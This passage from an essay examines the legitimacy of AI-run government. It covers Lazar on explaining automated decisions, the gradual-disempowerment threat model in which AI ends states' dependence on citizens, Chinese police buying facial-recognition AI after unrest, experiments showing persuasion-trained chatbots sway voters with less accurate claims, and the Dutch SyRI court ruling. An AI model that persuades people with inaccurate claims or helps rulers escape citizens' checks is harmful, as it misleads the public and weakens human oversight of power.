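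In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for AI systems that governments or companies use to exercise power over people by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. He argues that those who use these systems must explain their decisions to the whole political community as well as to the person affected, because reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether power is being used legitimately and with proper authority. Someone whose claim is refused needs to know why so that she can appeal. Other citizens need to know what rule the government applies to everyone, because they are responsible for that government.

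Under Lazar's requirement, a favourable poll cannot replace an explanation. If the public cannot tell whether a system treats people properly, 80 percent approval means that 80 percent have guessed that it does.

Human officials are often opaque too, so they are not necessarily easier to understand than algorithms. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A caseworker may not know why she distrusted a claimant, and the reason she writes in the file may be an excuse. Researchers can test software by running the same claim a thousand times and changing only the claimant's name, but no caseworker would agree to such a test.

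Testing software helps the public only if outsiders are allowed to do it. Software also repeats its mistakes. Suppose caseworkers wrongly reject 5,000 of 100,000 valid claims and software wrongly rejects only 3,000. If one caseworker misjudges a claim, another may give the person a fair hearing, but the software will reject the same 3,000 people each time they apply with the same data. They need a person or an independent body that can overrule it.

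### Rulers who need fewer people

Approval matters to rulers for a practical reason as well as a moral one. In a 1741 essay, Hume observed that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers depend on opinion. He wrote that even a tyrant who drives his subjects like animals must lead his guards like men. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The police and troops sent to stop them did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall was open within six weeks.

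Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. In their view, elections are only the visible part of what keeps governments serving people's interests. Governments also need workers who pay taxes, police and soldiers who obey, and officials who apply the law, all of whom can refuse. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and did most of its policing and administration, any state could become like this. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is.

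A state could come to be administered by AI without any AI system seizing power. Governments would automate to keep up with rival countries and to save money. Software also doesn't take bribes or form factions, which makes it attractive to rulers who fear their own officials.

There is some evidence that security agencies in China are already buying AI to deal with unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with almost three million government contracts. In 28,023 of these contracts, police and other security bodies bought from facial recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative unit below the province, rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

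Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore also estimated how AI purchases responded to unrest driven by weather, which affects whether people gather on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. This estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

They then tested whether the technology reduces unrest by looking at what happened when the weather favoured protest. A simple comparison of prefectures would mislead, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. In prefectures with one standard deviation more AI, such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less than it usually does. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no detectable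 difference, which suggests that the reduction comes from policing and not merely from having a modern local government.

The figure of a quarter is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to about a half. Local governments also did not receive AI at random, and censors may have hidden more unrest in heavily policed places. Beraja and colleagues doubt that censorship explains the pattern, because they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. They also say that AI is not the main source of China's political stability.

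In the study, police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards rulers needing fewer people's cooperation. A lack of protest in a prefecture also becomes weaker evidence that people there are content, because some who would have protested may have stayed at home for fear that a camera would identify them.

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues covers far more than facial recognition, and it has weak points. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. People organise, resist and change their minds about technology, as many Americans have done about licence-plate readers. The comparison with oil states is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*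 (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Automation would also make rulers need the cooperation of new groups, such as engineers and chip suppliers, though these groups would be far smaller than those of police officers and taxpayers.

Jedlička's objection is strongest for countries where resistance can succeed. In the Chinese data, unrest led security agencies to buy more AI, which seems to have reduced later unrest. How far a country could slide in the direction Kulveit and colleagues describe may therefore depend on whether its people already have courts, elections and a free press when automation begins.

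### When the system that governs can also persuade

AI can also change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by including many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

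Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested chatbots before real elections. In 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the typical effect of a television advertisement. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The participants had agreed to a conversation, and many real voters would close the window, so the effects in a campaign should be smaller.

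In a contested election, both sides can use chatbots to persuade voters, but a government without opponents faces no such competition. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines the state. A Chinese citizen who asks a chatbot whether social credit is fair is therefore using one whose makers must prevent it from attacking the government.

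In an AI-administered state, the same system might reject someone's claim and then persuade her that the rejection was fair. If approval rose after the government introduced such a system, the decisions might have improved or the system might argue well, and a poll would not show which. Researchers could apply Williams's question about the origin of a belief by telling a random half of users that the government had trained the system to win them over, then checking whether their approval lasts. The result would matter especially for people who already trust chatbots more readily than officials, as many participants in the Global Dialogues do.

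### Checks that do not depend on polls

Beetham's point that the evidence for legitimacy is public suggests that we can assess legitimacy by checking what a government does, whatever people think of it. In the Netherlands, for example, a 2014 law authorised SyRI, a system that combined data from public bodies on matters such as work, taxes and benefits to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the law, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

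The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good aim and that the state could use new technology for it. They objected that the state kept SyRI's model and risk indicators secret, so neither the people it flagged nor the court could check them. They also saw a danger that it would discriminate against poor people and migrants without anyone noticing. Their ruling did not depend on how many Dutch people approved of SyRI. The table lists what an outsider could have established without a survey.

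| Question | SyRI |
|---|---|
| Did a published law authorise the system? | Yes |
| Could outsiders examine how it worked? | No, the state kept the model secret |
| Did the state tell people that it had flagged them? | Not as a rule |
| Could an independent body stop it? | Yes, a court did |
| Did the government obey? | Yes, it stopped using SyRI and did not appeal |

These questions don't automatically favour Western governments. Meritown's regulation lists the rules for adding and deducting points, so its residents could learn more about how the town judged them than people in Dutch neighbourhoods could learn about SyRI. But a petitioner in Meritown who thought the rules unjust had no independent court to strike them down. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests also asking how many officials would have to refuse an unjust order before it failed. If officials could not stop the order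 by refusing, the state has lost a check, even if everyone in it is satisfied.

Courts can fail as well. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, and the country's highest administrative court backed the tax authority's harsh approach for years before changing course in 2019. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. In 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and private companies, which its opponents call "Super SyRI".
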